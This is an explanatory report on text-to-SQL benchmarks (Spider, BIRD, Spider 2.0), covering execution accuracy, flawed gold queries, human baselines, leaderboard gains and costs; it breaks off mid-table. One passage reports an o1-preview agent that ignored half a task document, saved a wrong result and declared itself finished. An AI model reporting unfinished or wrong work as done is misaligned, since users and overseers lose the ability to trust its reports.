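# Text-to-SQL benchmarks and enterprise use: why scores fall, and what they say about readiness to deploy

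## How text-to-SQL works and how it is scored

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard query language of relational databases. Companies keep their sales, customer and account records in these databases, but many of the people who want answers from them cannot write SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), traces the field's methods from hand-written rules and templates, through neural networks trained for the task, to the large language models behind today's chatbots.

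Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers prepared in advance. On some older benchmarks, which pair one clear question with one small database, the best systems come close to human accuracy, as Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*. Scores dropped steeply when benchmarks first used databases as large as those in companies. What the drop means for a company depends on what goes into a score, most of which can be shown with two small tables.

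### Two tables and one question

A relational database stores data in tables. In PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a widely used database product, a table is a named collection of rows; every row has the same named columns, and every column holds one type of data. Suppose a small shop has a table called `customers`:

| customer_id | name | last_login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2026-09-28 |
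| 2 | Ben | 2026-08-14 |
| 3 | Chloe | 2026-07-30 |
| 4 | Dev | 2026-09-02 |
| 5 | Eva | 2026-03-11 |

and a table called `orders`:

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2026-07-09 | 40 |
| 102 | 1 | 2026-09-28 | 25 |
| 103 | 2 | 2026-08-14 | 60 |
| 104 | 4 | 2026-05-20 | 35 |
| 105 | 5 | 2026-03-11 | 80 |

The schema describes the structure of the database without its data: two tables, their seven columns, and the link from `customer_id` in `orders` to a row in `customers`.

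Early on 1 October 2026 the owner types: "How many active customers did we have last quarter?" In this shop a customer is active in a quarter if he or she placed at least one order in it. The staff all know this. The database contains no trace of it. A correct query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-10-01';
```

The `FROM` line names the table, the `WHERE` lines keep only the orders from July to September, and the `SELECT` line counts the customers who placed them. `DISTINCT` makes the database count Ana once even though she ordered twice. The result is 2, for Ana and Ben.

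A system can get this wrong in two quite different ways. It might write:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE active = 1;
```

There is no column called `active`, so the database returns an error message and no number. That is a nuisance, but it misleads nobody. Or the system might write:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers
WHERE last_login >= '2026-07-01'
  AND last_login < '2026-10-01';
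```

This query runs and returns 4, which is the correct number of customers who logged in last quarter but the wrong answer to the owner's question. A query that runs and returns a plausible but wrong result is a silent error. The owner would notice the error with five customers, but probably not with forty thousand.

This ambiguity arises in practice. A developer writing on DZone, a site for programmers, describes a prototype that had trouble with the same phrase, because an active customer could be one with a login, a purchase or both. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who spends "tons of time" telling similar tables apart, only some of which include logged-out users.

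Most errors now also seem to be silent. In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in pilot tests that only 3% of incorrect queries raised an error when run. This limits the usual remedy, which is to show the model the error message and let it try again. In the system for astronomers described in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), this remedy repaired every failing query except those that timed out and one with an undefined column. It did nothing for queries that ran but returned the wrong result, because they produced no error message.

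### Gold queries and execution accuracy

A benchmark scores a system by comparing its answer to each question with a gold query, the SQL that the benchmark's annotators wrote as correct. For BIRD, a widely used benchmark, two annotators independently wrote a query for each question (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023, *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*). If the two queries returned the same result, experts picked the better one. If not, the annotators and experts discussed them until they agreed.

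The simplest way to use a gold query is to check whether the system wrote the same text. Dave and colleagues point out how badly this works: two queries that list the same two conditions in a different order return the same rows, yet one of them would fail. Most benchmarks therefore run both queries and compare what comes back. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the results agree:

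$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n = \hat{V}_n)$$

Here N is the number of questions, V_n is the result of the gold query for question n, and V̂_n is the result of the system's query. The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the two results are identical and 0 when they are not. Six questions about the shop, with invented answers from an invented system, show the arithmetic:

| Question | Gold result | System's result | Score |
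|---|---|---|---|
| How many customers do we have? | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| What were last quarter's orders worth? | 125 | 125 | 1 |
| Who ordered last quarter? | Ana, Ben | Ben, Ana | 1 |
| Who has spent more than 50 in total? | Ana, Ben, Eva | Ana 65, Ben 60, Eva 80 | 0 |
| What is the average order worth? | 48 | error: no column `total` | 0 |
| How many active customers did we have last quarter? | 2 | 4 | 0 |

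The system's execution accuracy is 3/6, or 50%. This metric gives the same penalty to the harmless failure in the fifth row and the silent error in the sixth, though a company would hardly consider them equally bad.

The scores for the third and fourth rows depend on how the results are compared. The official BIRD procedure, which *ReToolSQL* (2026) follows, compares the two results as unordered sets of rows, so "Ben, Ana" matches "Ana, Ben", but an extra column makes every row different. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark modelled on company data work, uses a looser rule that accepts an answer if every column of the gold result appears somewhere in it. Under that rule the fourth row scores 1, and the same system rises to 4/6, or 67%, with the same queries. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list further differences between scoring scripts, such as how they treat empty results,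 and built their toolkit partly because of these differences.

Some questions also have more than one right answer. Spider 2.0 was originally released with a single gold query per task. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), an extension of that benchmark, the Spider 2.0 maintainers later found that many tasks have several valid queries with different correct results, and they have kept updating the scoring since. The owner's question has two defensible answers, 2 and 4, until someone defines "active". If the gold query accepts only one of them, the score depends on guessing the intended definition. Execution accuracy can also misjudge an answer when a wrong query happens to return the right result or when the gold query itself is wrong.

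### Finding the columns and knowing the rules

Turning a question into a query involves two tasks that come up repeatedly later in this report. One is schema linking, which means finding the tables and columns a question refers to. In the shop example, the system has to match "customers" to `customer_id` in `orders`, not to the `customers` table. It has to match "last quarter" to `order_date` and work out the start and end dates, which requires knowing today's date and whether the shop's quarters follow the calendar year.

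A system that misses a needed column usually gets the question wrong. In *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (2025), execution accuracy on questions where the linking step had left out a needed column was between 15% and 40%, depending on the dataset, and many of the correct results were coincidences. But a separate linking step doesn't always help. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that no form of linking significantly raised accuracy on BIRD, and one form lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 4.24 points. The likely reason is that there was little to filter. For one of the models, the average prompt without linking was 421 tokens (word fragments), about a page of text. By contrast, OpenAI's data platform holds 70,000 datasets, and Xu and colleagues describe finding the right table there as one of the slowest parts of an analysis.

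External knowledge is any information the answer requires but the schema does not contain. Li and colleagues sort it into four kinds: calculations (how to compute a percentage), knowledge of a professional field (what net income is), synonyms, and explanations of stored values (a basketball centre appears in the data as `pos = C`). BIRD attaches it to the question as a short hint. For the shop, the hint would read "active means at least one order in the period", which should be enough for a competent model to answer correctly.

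In a company, somebody first has to find that sentence, if anyone ever wrote it down.

### One query or many steps

The classic format is single-turn. On the owner's question it goes like this:

1. A program puts the question, the schema and any hint into one prompt.
2. The model returns one query.
3. The scoring script runs the query and compares the result with the gold result.

If the hint is missing, the model has to choose between logins and orders, and nothing after step 2 can correct a bad choice.

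In the agentic format the system works in steps and sees the outcome of each before taking the next. Suppose the shop also has a folder of documents:

1. The agent lists the tables and columns and finds none for "active".
2. It searches the folder for the word and finds a note with the shop's definition.
3. It runs a first query without `DISTINCT` and gets 3.
4. It lists the rows behind the 3 and finds customer 1 twice.
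5. It adds `DISTINCT`, gets 2, and answers.

When the documentation doesn't settle what a question means, it makes sense for the system to ask the user. Liu and Erdelt argue in *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* that real questions are routinely ambiguous and that an interactive system should ask for clarification before it commits to a plausible but wrong query. OpenAI's agent asks when instructions are unclear, but if nobody replies it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question without dates.

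"Agentic" covers a wide range of systems. In the toolkit of Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the agentic baseline runs a candidate query, reads the error and tries again. That loop would fix the query with the invented `active` column but would not change the login count. At the other end, Lei and colleagues give the agent a live database and a project folder of code and documentation, and let it edit and run code until it has a final result. That result can be text, a table or a changed database, so comparing the output of two queries is no longer enough. A script scores each task 0 or 1, and the success rate is the share of tasks that pass.

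Adding steps can also introduce errors. Hong and colleagues found that a model told to correct a query that is already right tends to change it anyway, and that the resulting errors offset many of the repairs.

### Four ways in which tests differ

Benchmarks differ in schema size, the amount of interaction they allow, the external context an answer depends on, and SQL dialect. Each database product accepts its own dialect, or variant of SQL, and dialects differ in operations that business questions often need, such as date calculations. For example, the first day of the quarter in which an order was placed is `DATE_TRUNC('quarter', order_date)` in Snowflake and `DATE_TRUNC(order_date, QUARTER)` in BigQuery. SQLite, the small database engine used in many academic tests, has no `DATE_TRUNC` function. Three benchmarks illustrate how widely tests vary, with column counts taken from Lei and colleagues.

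| Benchmark | Columns per database, on average | Interaction | External context | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (2018) | 27 | none | none | SQLite |
| BIRD (2023) | 54 | none | a short hint with the question | SQLite |
| Spider 2.0 (2024) | 744 | agent explores database and files | documents and project code | those of six database products |

Everything changes between the first row and the last, so a fall in scores between them does not show which change caused it. To separate the causes, researchers sometimes give the system part of the answer, such as the names of the right tables, and measure how much the score rises. They call this an oracle setting.

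Scores also depend on the scaffold, the code and prompts around a model that split the task into steps and control what information the model receives. The same model can score very differently in two scaffolds, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

People choosing a system look at these scores despite the many conditions attached, mostly because testing systems on their own data takes a lot of work. A company has to collect its own questions and have people who know the tables write a gold query for each. OpenAI did this for its internal agent. Its staff wrote reference queries for the metrics they most care about, and they rerun the whole set continuously during development to catch answers that get worse. A buyer comparing five products without such a set can use the public leaderboards, where every system has answered the same questions. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*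 (Jin, Choi and colleagues) credits benchmarks in database research with setting clear targets and allowing fair comparison, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) says the community depends on them to select the best technique for deployment. Both papers criticize the benchmarks' quality but don't dispute that people use them this way.

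## Spider and BIRD: one question, one database, one query

The claim that language models write SQL about as well as people rests largely on BIRD. Li and colleagues released it in 2023 to fill gaps they saw in Spider, then the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. In both, a system gets one question about one database and must return one query.

### Spider: unfamiliar databases, clear questions

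Before 2018, most text-to-SQL test sets covered a single database, and the same queries appeared in training and testing with only the question reworded. A model could score above 80% by memorising which query went with which kind of question. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) was designed to prevent this by using different databases for training and testing. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours writing its 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries for 200 databases.

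Testing on unseen databases made the test much harder. The best system got 33.0% of the queries right when Yu and colleagues allowed questions about the same database in both the training and test sets, but the best result on unseen databases was 12.4%.

One of the items they class as hard is "Which countries in Europe have at least 3 car manufacturers?" The gold query, with shorter names for the tables, is:

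```sql
SELECT c.country_name
FROM countries AS c
JOIN continents AS k ON c.continent = k.cont_id
JOIN car_makers AS m ON c.country_id = m.country
WHERE k.continent = 'Europe'
GROUP BY c.country_name
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 3;
```

The system has to see that the answer is spread over three tables, connect them through the right columns, count the manufacturers in each country and drop the countries with fewer than three. Yu and colleagues deliberately spared it from having to work out what the question means. Their annotators avoided questions such as which class is the most popular, because "popular" could refer to ratings or to enrolment. They also left out questions that need common knowledge, such as knowing that the people who "report to John" are those whose manager is John. These rules would have excluded the shop owner's question about active customers. The annotators also spelled out abbreviated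 column names, so that `stu_id` became "student id".

Spider's 2018 scoring compared the clauses of the generated and reference queries and ignored values such as 'Europe'. Later Spider results use execution accuracy, and the top score rose from 53.5% to 85.3% in the three years to 2023.

### BIRD: real data and a written hint

Li and colleagues doubted that a score of 85.3% on Spider meant much for real databases, because Spider's databases average only about 2,000 rows. BIRD's average 549,000 rows, and the largest takes up 4.5 GB. The benchmark has 12,751 questions about 95 databases from 37 professional fields. About a third of the databases come from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and almost half from a collection at a university in Prague. The team assembled the rest from open tables. The organisers keep 15 databases, with 1,789 questions, as a secret test set and run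 submitted systems on it themselves.

Real data is messy. One BIRD database stores salaries as text, with "US$" and commas in it, so a query for the average salary has to strip those characters and convert what remains into numbers. Other columns hold codes that mean nothing to an outsider. One question about a bank reads: "Among the weekly issuance accounts, how many have a loan of under 200000?" With shorter table names again, the gold query is:

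```sql
SELECT COUNT(l.account_id)
FROM loan AS l
JOIN account AS a ON l.account_id = a.account_id
WHERE a.frequency = 'POPLATEK TYDNE'
  AND l.amount < 200000;
```

The SQL is easier than in the Spider query, but the question is difficult because the bank's records are in Czech and nothing in the wording indicates the value 'POPLATEK TYDNE'. By Li and colleagues' count, 70.1% of BIRD's questions depend on knowing what a stored value means. BIRD supplies such facts in a short hint, called "evidence", that comes with the question. A system receives the question, the database and the evidence, and returns one query in SQLite's dialect.

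BIRD has a second metric for speed, since a careless query over a large table can take very long. Its valid efficiency score multiplies each correct answer by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{running time of the gold query}}{\text{running time of the system's query}}}$$

so a correct query that takes four times as long as the gold query counts as half. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 60.77 on this metric, more than its execution accuracy of 54.89%. When its queries were right, they tended to run faster than the annotators'.

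### What the evidence is worth

Li and colleagues ran their models with and without the evidence. These are the execution accuracies on the secret test set, in per cent, from 2023:

| | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B (a small model trained on BIRD) | 11.17 | 24.05 | 12.88 |
| ChatGPT | 26.77 | 39.30 | 12.53 |
| Claude 2 | 34.60 | 49.02 | 14.42 |
| GPT-4 | 34.88 | 54.89 | 20.01 |
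| Human annotators | 72.37 | 92.96 | 20.59 |

The last row shows that people who write SQL for a living or study databases got more than a quarter of the questions wrong without the hint, and gained as much from it as GPT-4 did. A large part of BIRD's difficulty therefore comes from missing facts, which skill at SQL can't replace. The hint still helped as systems improved. The benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists two entries from May 2024 for an IBM system, which scored 67.86% with the hint and 57.13% without it.

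The hints supplied with BIRD questions simplify the task. The SQL annotators wrote each hint while writing the gold query, to record the outside knowledge they had used, so the hint reflects the same reading of the question as the query. Some hints contain errors, but the system never has to search for the right one or weigh it against a rival definition. The leaderboard accordingly labels this condition "Oracle Knowledge".

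Sometimes the hint contains most of the answer. One BIRD question asks what percentage of the recipes from a certain source are sodium-free. Its evidence gives the full formula (the number of recipes where `sodium = 0` divided by the number of all recipes, times 100), so the model only has to translate it into SQL.

Models can fail even when they are given the fact they need. In 2023 ChatGPT sometimes copied formulas such as `DIVIDE(SUM(spent), COUNT(spent))` from the hints into its queries, although this notation is not valid SQL. On the sodium question, a much newer model counted every recipe with a value below 5, a plausible definition that the supplied evidence was meant to rule out. BIRD's standard setting tests whether a model can use a supplied fact, but not the separate skill of finding it.

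### How people scored 92.96%

The human figure comes from BIRD's own SQL annotators, data engineers and database students who had each answered at least nine of ten questions correctly on an entrance test. They worked through the benchmark in ten batches. Experts corrected their mistakes during the first eight, which became the public training and development data, and Li and colleagues regard those batches as a learning period.

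The last two batches became the test set. The annotators first answered these questions without help. They and the experts then followed the usual procedure of independent second attempts and discussion to produce the gold queries. The human score is the share of first attempts that returned the same result as the gold query.

So 92.96% measures how often a trained annotator, who had the evidence and had already worked through thousands of similar questions, gave a first answer that matched the one the same team later settled on. An analyst new to BIRD would probably score lower, because many questions leave small choices open, such as whether to remove duplicates, and the annotators had learned the benchmark's conventions. Agreement within one team may also inflate the figure, since a misreading that everyone shared would count as correct. The figure is a fair target for systems trained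 on the same style of question, but a poor estimate of how often company analysts are right.

### From 55% to 82%

The table tracks the top scores on BIRD's secret test set when systems are given evidence along with the question. It includes only scores whose date and system are on record. The figures up to 2024 come from BIRD's website.

| Date | System | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4, one prompt | 54.89% |
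| January 2024 | MCS-SQL with GPT-4 | 65.45% |
| July 2024 | Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.83% |
| November 2025 | Google's specially trained Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.13% |
| June 2026 | Google's Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04% |
| August 2026 | best system on the leaderboard | 82% |

Many of the gains came from scaffolds, which typically use separate steps to narrow down the tables and columns, write several candidate queries, repair those that fail, and choose among them. *A new top score* (Pourreza and Kubik, 2025) describes a different approach that Google took in 2025. Google entered a track for single models that forbids complicated scaffolds but allows a simple vote among several answers from the same model. It filtered faulty examples out of BIRD's training data and trained Gemini on the rest together with related tasks.

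Gemini-SQL2 followed in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google built it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and published neither the model nor a paper. General-purpose models trailed it, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting reaching about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. By August the best leaderboard entry stood at 82% (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Putting Task Expertise into RL*), still 11 points below the human figure.

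Some of those 11 points come from errors in the benchmark rather than in the systems. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) traced more than two-thirds of apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark to faulty gold labels. In September 2023, BIRD's maintainers corrected the errors they found in the public development questions, and GPT-4's score on those questions rose from 46.35% to 49.15% with no change to the model.

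### ReViSQL-K2.6 and the human mark

A group at the University of Illinois built the system that reached the human figure, described in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026). They suspected that errors in the training data were holding models back. They started from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and trained it with reinforcement learning. The model writes a query, a program rewards it if the result matches that of the gold query, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so if the gold query is wrong, the model learns the mistake.

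SQL experts therefore reviewed about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions in two to four rounds and corrected something in 61% of them, including the evidence in 18%. Training on the cleaned questions raised the model's accuracy by 7.2 points, while training on the original set, which is 3.8 times as big, lowered it by 7.0. For example, many original gold queries omit `DISTINCT` where a customer or user can appear twice. A model trained on them used it correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it, an error that can count the same person twice.

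Zhu and Choi also changed the reward. In a trial run, on average 32.8% of the queries that earned a reward were not equivalent to the gold query and had matched it by luck. For example, a query averaged the prices of single items when the question was about whole orders, and got the right number because that customer had only ever ordered one item at a time. The new reward is

$$R = \rho - 0.1\,v$$

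where ρ is 0 if the result is wrong, 1 if it is right, and 0.8 if it is right but a separate program finds a case in which the two queries would differ. The number v counts broken rules about the evidence. The model has to restate each piece of evidence as a condition on the query and, before it answers, check that the query meets it. In the trial, failures caused by ignored evidence fell from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23. The new reward added 2.8 to 3.8 points on top of the cleaned data.

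In use, the model may run up to five exploratory queries before its final one, which the original one-shot format didn't allow. To get a more reliable answer, the system makes 16 independent attempts, groups them by the result they return, and picks a query at random from the largest group. On the shop's question, if ten attempts returned 2 and six returned 4, it would answer 2. Voting removes occasional errors, but it can't correct a misinterpretation that most attempts share.

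Zhu and Choi tested the model on 498 BIRD development questions after experts had corrected the gold queries. A single attempt scored 91.4%, and a vote over 16 attempts scored 93.0%. When the experts had also corrected the questions and the evidence, the scores were 93.8% and 94.2%. In an earlier version of the paper, from March, they reported 93.2% with a different base model. Dave and colleagues call that result the first report of human-level accuracy on BIRD.

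The "human-level" label rests on an imperfect comparison. The system's 93.0% beats the human 92.96% by less than one question out of 498, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 90.4% to 94.9%. The human figure also comes from different questions, the secret test set with its original gold queries, so Zhu and Choi call it a proxy. A fair comparison would require people to answer the same 498 questions. The gap to other systems, however, is well outside the margin of error. The strongest published scaffold Zhu and Choi tested, running on GPT-5.2, scored 82.9% on the same questions.

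Zhu and colleagues give the cost as $0.56 per question with the vote. They report scores in the mid-80s for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest general models, at roughly seven to eight times the price. Those scores date from August 2026, and scores for newer models are hard to find. A single attempt by ReViSQL-K2.6 costs about 3.5 cents. The vote adds 1.6 points, but a company with 10,000 questions a day would pay about $5,600 a day with it, compared with $350 without it.

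### What a high score is evidence of

A system that does well on Spider can read a schema it has never seen, choose and connect the right tables, and express grouping, ranking and nested conditions in SQL. A high BIRD score shows that it can also handle badly formatted values and apply a rule it is given in writing. These abilities were not routine in 2023. When Li and colleagues examined 500 of ChatGPT's errors on BIRD, 41.6% were wrong choices of tables or columns, and in another 40.8% ChatGPT misremembered or invented parts of the database.

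The best system now fails for other reasons. Zhu and Choi went through 64 wrong answers by ReViSQL-K2.6 and judged that in 44 of them the question had more than one reasonable reading. "Fresno schools", for example, could mean schools in the city or in the county. Zhu and Choi were judging their own system, so the share may be too high, but their examples are convincing. In 12 of the other 20 failures, the query left out a condition that the structure of the data required, such as one excluding rows in a schools table that do not describe schools. A user would then see a plausible list with some extra entries.

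Some faults that a user would notice don't affect the score. BIRD compares results as unordered sets because its annotators could not agree on when to remove duplicates. If a question asks for the top five students in descending order, a query that returns the right students in the wrong order still passes. Li and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of the questions are of this kind.

Zhu and Choi's results partly show how far these abilities carry over to harder work. They trained a second model, based on Qwen3-235B, on the same cleaned data but without the new reward. With one answer per question, it scored 88.75% on the fully corrected BIRD questions and 37.04% on 135 questions from Spider 2.0. Both sets use SQLite, so dialect cannot explain the drop. Faulty gold queries in Spider 2.0 may account for some of it, but its questions are also much harder, with gold queries about five times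 as long as BIRD's on average.

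## Spider 2.0: design and first results

The 135 questions on which Zhu and Choi's model did badly come from Spider 2.0, which a team led from the University of Hong Kong released in November 2024. Lei and colleagues, who include the first author of the original Spider, wanted it to resemble the work of a company's data team. The first version of their paper reports that their best system solved 17.0% of the tasks, and a revised version reports 21.3%. Each version compares its result with 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD.

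Agents have since scored above 90% on one part of the benchmark. The early results are still useful because Lei and colleagues also tested the same older methods on all three benchmarks, so readers can see how much of the fall in scores is due to the questions.

### Queries first, questions second

Unlike BIRD's annotators, who started from questions, Lei and colleagues started from queries that other people had already published.

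Most of the databases in Spider 2.0 come from the public collections on BigQuery and Snowflake, two cloud services on which companies store and query large amounts of data. A database qualified if it had more than 200 columns or a nested structure, meaning columns that contain lists or records of their own. Of the 213 databases chosen, 74 are on BigQuery, 54 on Snowflake and 85 on four smaller products, including SQLite. They include New York taxi trips, patents, weather records and the visitor logs of Google's merchandise shop.

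For these databases the team gathered 1,021 SQL queries from tutorials and forums. Each had to contain more than 50 tokens (here, pieces of text separated by spaces) and come from a real project or tutorial. They also gathered 157 projects for dbt, a tool data teams use to chain many queries that turn raw tables into tidy ones for reporting. They kept 547 queries and 78 projects, which account for nearly all of the 632 tasks.

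A language model may well have seen a published query during training, so eight of the paper's authors, all trained in computer science, rewrote the queries. In 84.2% of the examples they changed surface features such as filter values or the format of the answer, and in 42% they changed what the query computes. For example, they merged a query that found the 50 weather stations nearest to Chicago with one that counted New York bike trips on rainy and dry days. The new question is about New York bike trips, and the system first has to find the weather station nearest to the city centre.

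They wrote the questions only after that. They found it hard to make a question both natural and unambiguous, so they wrote two wordings for different settings. In the natural wording of one question, a user asks for "the details" of the five longest bike-share trips in the second half of 2017, and a file in the task folder shows which columns the answer needs. The explicit wording lists all twelve columns in the question.

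At least three annotators reviewed every example. The first round of checks found errors in 45% of them and the second in 5%, which the team then corrected. Later audits still found many errors.

### How much bigger the task is

Lei and colleagues compared Spider 2.0 with older benchmarks, including Spider and BIRD. They counted only functions specific to one database product, and the counts for Spider and BIRD come from the development questions.

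| Benchmark | Test databases | Columns per database | Tokens per gold query | Special functions per gold query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 40 | 27.1 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| BIRD | 15 | 54.2 | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| Spider 2.0-lite | 158 | 803.6 | 144.5 | 6.5 |
| Spider 2.0-snow | 152 | 812.1 | 161.8 | 6.8 |
| Spider 2.0 (full) | 213 | 743.5 | 148.3 | 7.1 |

A Spider 2.0-snow database has 15 times as many columns as one in BIRD. The average database in the full Spider 2.0 set holds 5.3 billion rows, nearly 10,000 times as many as the average BIRD database.

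Because of the size, a prompt that contains the whole schema may not fit into the model, in which case the team's scripts cut off the beginning. Looking up stored values also becomes expensive. On BIRD, a system can search the columns for a value such as 'POPLATEK TYDNE' before it writes a filter. Lei and colleagues skipped this step for all single-query methods on BigQuery because searching terabytes of data would have cost too much, and they concede that this may have hurt the scores.

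Only 82 of Spider 2.0's 632 tasks (13%) come with an external document that the system needs to produce the answer.

### Full, lite and snow

The full benchmark uses the agentic format described earlier, with a live database and a folder of project files. For comparison with older methods, the team also made two single-turn versions of 547 questions each, with the schema and any documents in the prompt. Spider 2.0-lite has questions on BigQuery (214), Snowflake (198) and SQLite (135), while Spider 2.0-snow uses only Snowflake. Neither includes the dbt projects. Lei and colleagues don't consider these versions easier than the full one, because a system that can't run a trial query has less information.

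According to Lei and colleagues' project website, the maintainers began recommending agents for lite and snow in December 2024, with result tables as the output instead of SQL. In May 2025 they replaced the 632-task version with 68 dbt tasks. A "Spider 2.0" score from after that date therefore usually means an agent's score on snow or lite, and it isn't comparable with the 21.3%. The examples and scoring scripts have changed too, so even scores on the same version can move slightly over time.

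### One task, from question to query

A task about Google's merchandise shop asks for the "conversion rate from product list pages to product detail pages" in all sessions on 2 January 2021. A list page shows a range of products, such as all mugs, and a detail page shows a single mug. The answer indicates how often people who look at a list page then open one of the products.

1. The system has to find the data. The shop's logs come from Google Analytics 4, a widely used service for measuring web traffic, which saves every action by a visitor as an event and writes one table per day. The table for this question is `events_20210102`.
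2. It has to unpack a nested column. The address of the page and the session number have no columns of their own. They sit in `event_params`, where each cell contains a whole list of names and values.
3. It has to find out which pages are list pages. No column records this. A document in the task folder gives rules based on the web address: the address has to contain one of 16 shop categories in a certain position, and a plus sign in its last part marks a detail page.
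4. It has to put each visitor's pages in order and check which type of page came next.
5. It has to divide one count by another.

A shortened query in BigQuery's dialect, with the address rules in words, looks like this:

```sql
WITH page_views AS (
  SELECT
    user_pseudo_id AS visitor,
    event_timestamp AS viewed_at,
    (SELECT value.int_value FROM UNNEST(event_params)
     WHERE key = 'ga_session_id') AS session,
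    (SELECT value.string_value FROM UNNEST(event_params)
     WHERE key = 'page_location') AS address
  FROM `bigquery-public-data.ga4_obfuscated_sample_ecommerce.events_20210102`
  WHERE event_name = 'page_view'
),
labelled AS (
  SELECT *, CASE
      WHEN /* shop category, "+" in last part */ THEN 'detail'
      WHEN /* shop category, no "+" in last part */ THEN 'list'
    END AS page_type
  FROM page_views
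),
ordered AS (
  SELECT *, LEAD(page_type) OVER (
      PARTITION BY visitor, session ORDER BY viewed_at) AS next_type
  FROM labelled
)
SELECT COUNTIF(page_type = 'list' AND next_type = 'detail')
       / COUNTIF(page_type = 'list') AS conversion_rate
FROM ordered;
```

`UNNEST` unpacks the list inside a cell, and `LEAD` fetches a value from the next row of the same session. For an invented visitor who looks at three pages, the intermediate result would be:

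| Time | Address after the shop's name | Type | Next type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | /Apparel/Mens | list | detail |
| 10:02 | /Apparel/Mens/Google+Crew+Tee | detail | list |
| 10:04 | /Drinkware/Mugs | list | none |

The team's step-by-step plan divides by views of list pages. One of the two views led to a detail page, so the rate is 50%. Dividing by sessions would give 100%, because the only session with a list page also reached a detail page. Neither the question nor the document makes clear which rate the user wants.

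The task also shows where the benchmark's queries come from. In 2022 a GitHub user, khunreus, posted a query on the same sample data that sorts pages into list and detail pages using the same 16 categories. In May 2024 another user, lfy79001, posted a copy limited to 2 January 2021. Lei and colleagues say they changed a query about the order of page views into one about the conversion rate.

The public query and the document differ in a way that can change the result. Under the document's rules, an address with a plus sign in its fourth or fifth part cannot be a list page, but khunreus's query checks only the last part. The query therefore counts a page such as /Google+Redesign/Apparel as a list page, although the document's rules exclude it. If the gold query kept the public version's test, a system that followed the document exactly could be marked wrong.

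Most failures had simpler causes. In a related case, an agent running OpenAI's o1-preview read the right document but ignored half of it. It counted every address that contained a category name as a detail page, whether or not the last part contained a plus sign. The query ran without an error, and the agent saved the wrong result and declared itself finished.

### The same methods on old and new questions

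The gap between 21.3% on Spider 2.0 and 91.2% on Spider or 73.0% on BIRD reflects differences in model, method and scoring as well as in the benchmarks. The Spider 2.0 score comes from o1-preview working as an agent, with a script checking each final output. The other two come from systems based on GPT-4, an older model, that their developers had built for Spider and BIRD.

A better comparison uses the same methods on all the tests. Lei and colleagues took four that had done well on the older benchmarks. DAIL-SQL puts carefully chosen worked examples into the prompt, DIN-SQL splits the question into smaller tasks, and CHESS first filters the schema. CodeS-15B is a smaller open model that its developers trained on text-to-SQL data. These are the execution accuracies from 2024, in per cent:

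| Method | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-lite | Spider 2.0-snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL-SQL + GPT-4o | 86.6 | 57.4 | 5.68 | 2.20 |
| CHESS + GPT-4o | 87.2 | 66.7 | 3.84 | 1.28 |
| DIN-SQL + GPT-4o | 85.3 | 55.9 | 1.46 | 0.00 |
| CodeS-15B | 85.4 | 59.3 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

DAIL-SQL correctly answered about 31 of the 547 lite questions and 12 of the 547 snow questions. This fall is steeper than the headline one, and neither a weaker method nor a harsher scoring rule can explain it. Spider 2.0's scoring rule is looser, since it accepts extra columns. Lei and colleagues had also adapted the prompts by adding sample values, the documents and notes on the dialect.

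The comparison is imperfect because the older scores seem to come from earlier runs. DIN-SQL's 85.3% is the score that topped Spider in 2023, before GPT-4o existed. But a newer model is unlikely to have done much worse on Spider and BIRD, so the fall in scores would still be about as large.

### Letting the model look at the database

Did the agentic format make the full benchmark so hard? The lite and snow questions offer a way to check, because the team ran GPT-4o on them both with a single query and as an agent. Their agent, Spider-Agent, can list tables, look up columns, fetch sample rows, run SQL, edit files and use the command line, for up to 30 steps. The scores, in per cent, are:

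| GPT-4o | Spider 2.0-lite | Spider 2.0-snow |
|---|---|---|
| DAIL-SQL (one query, no feedback) | 5.68 | 2.20 |
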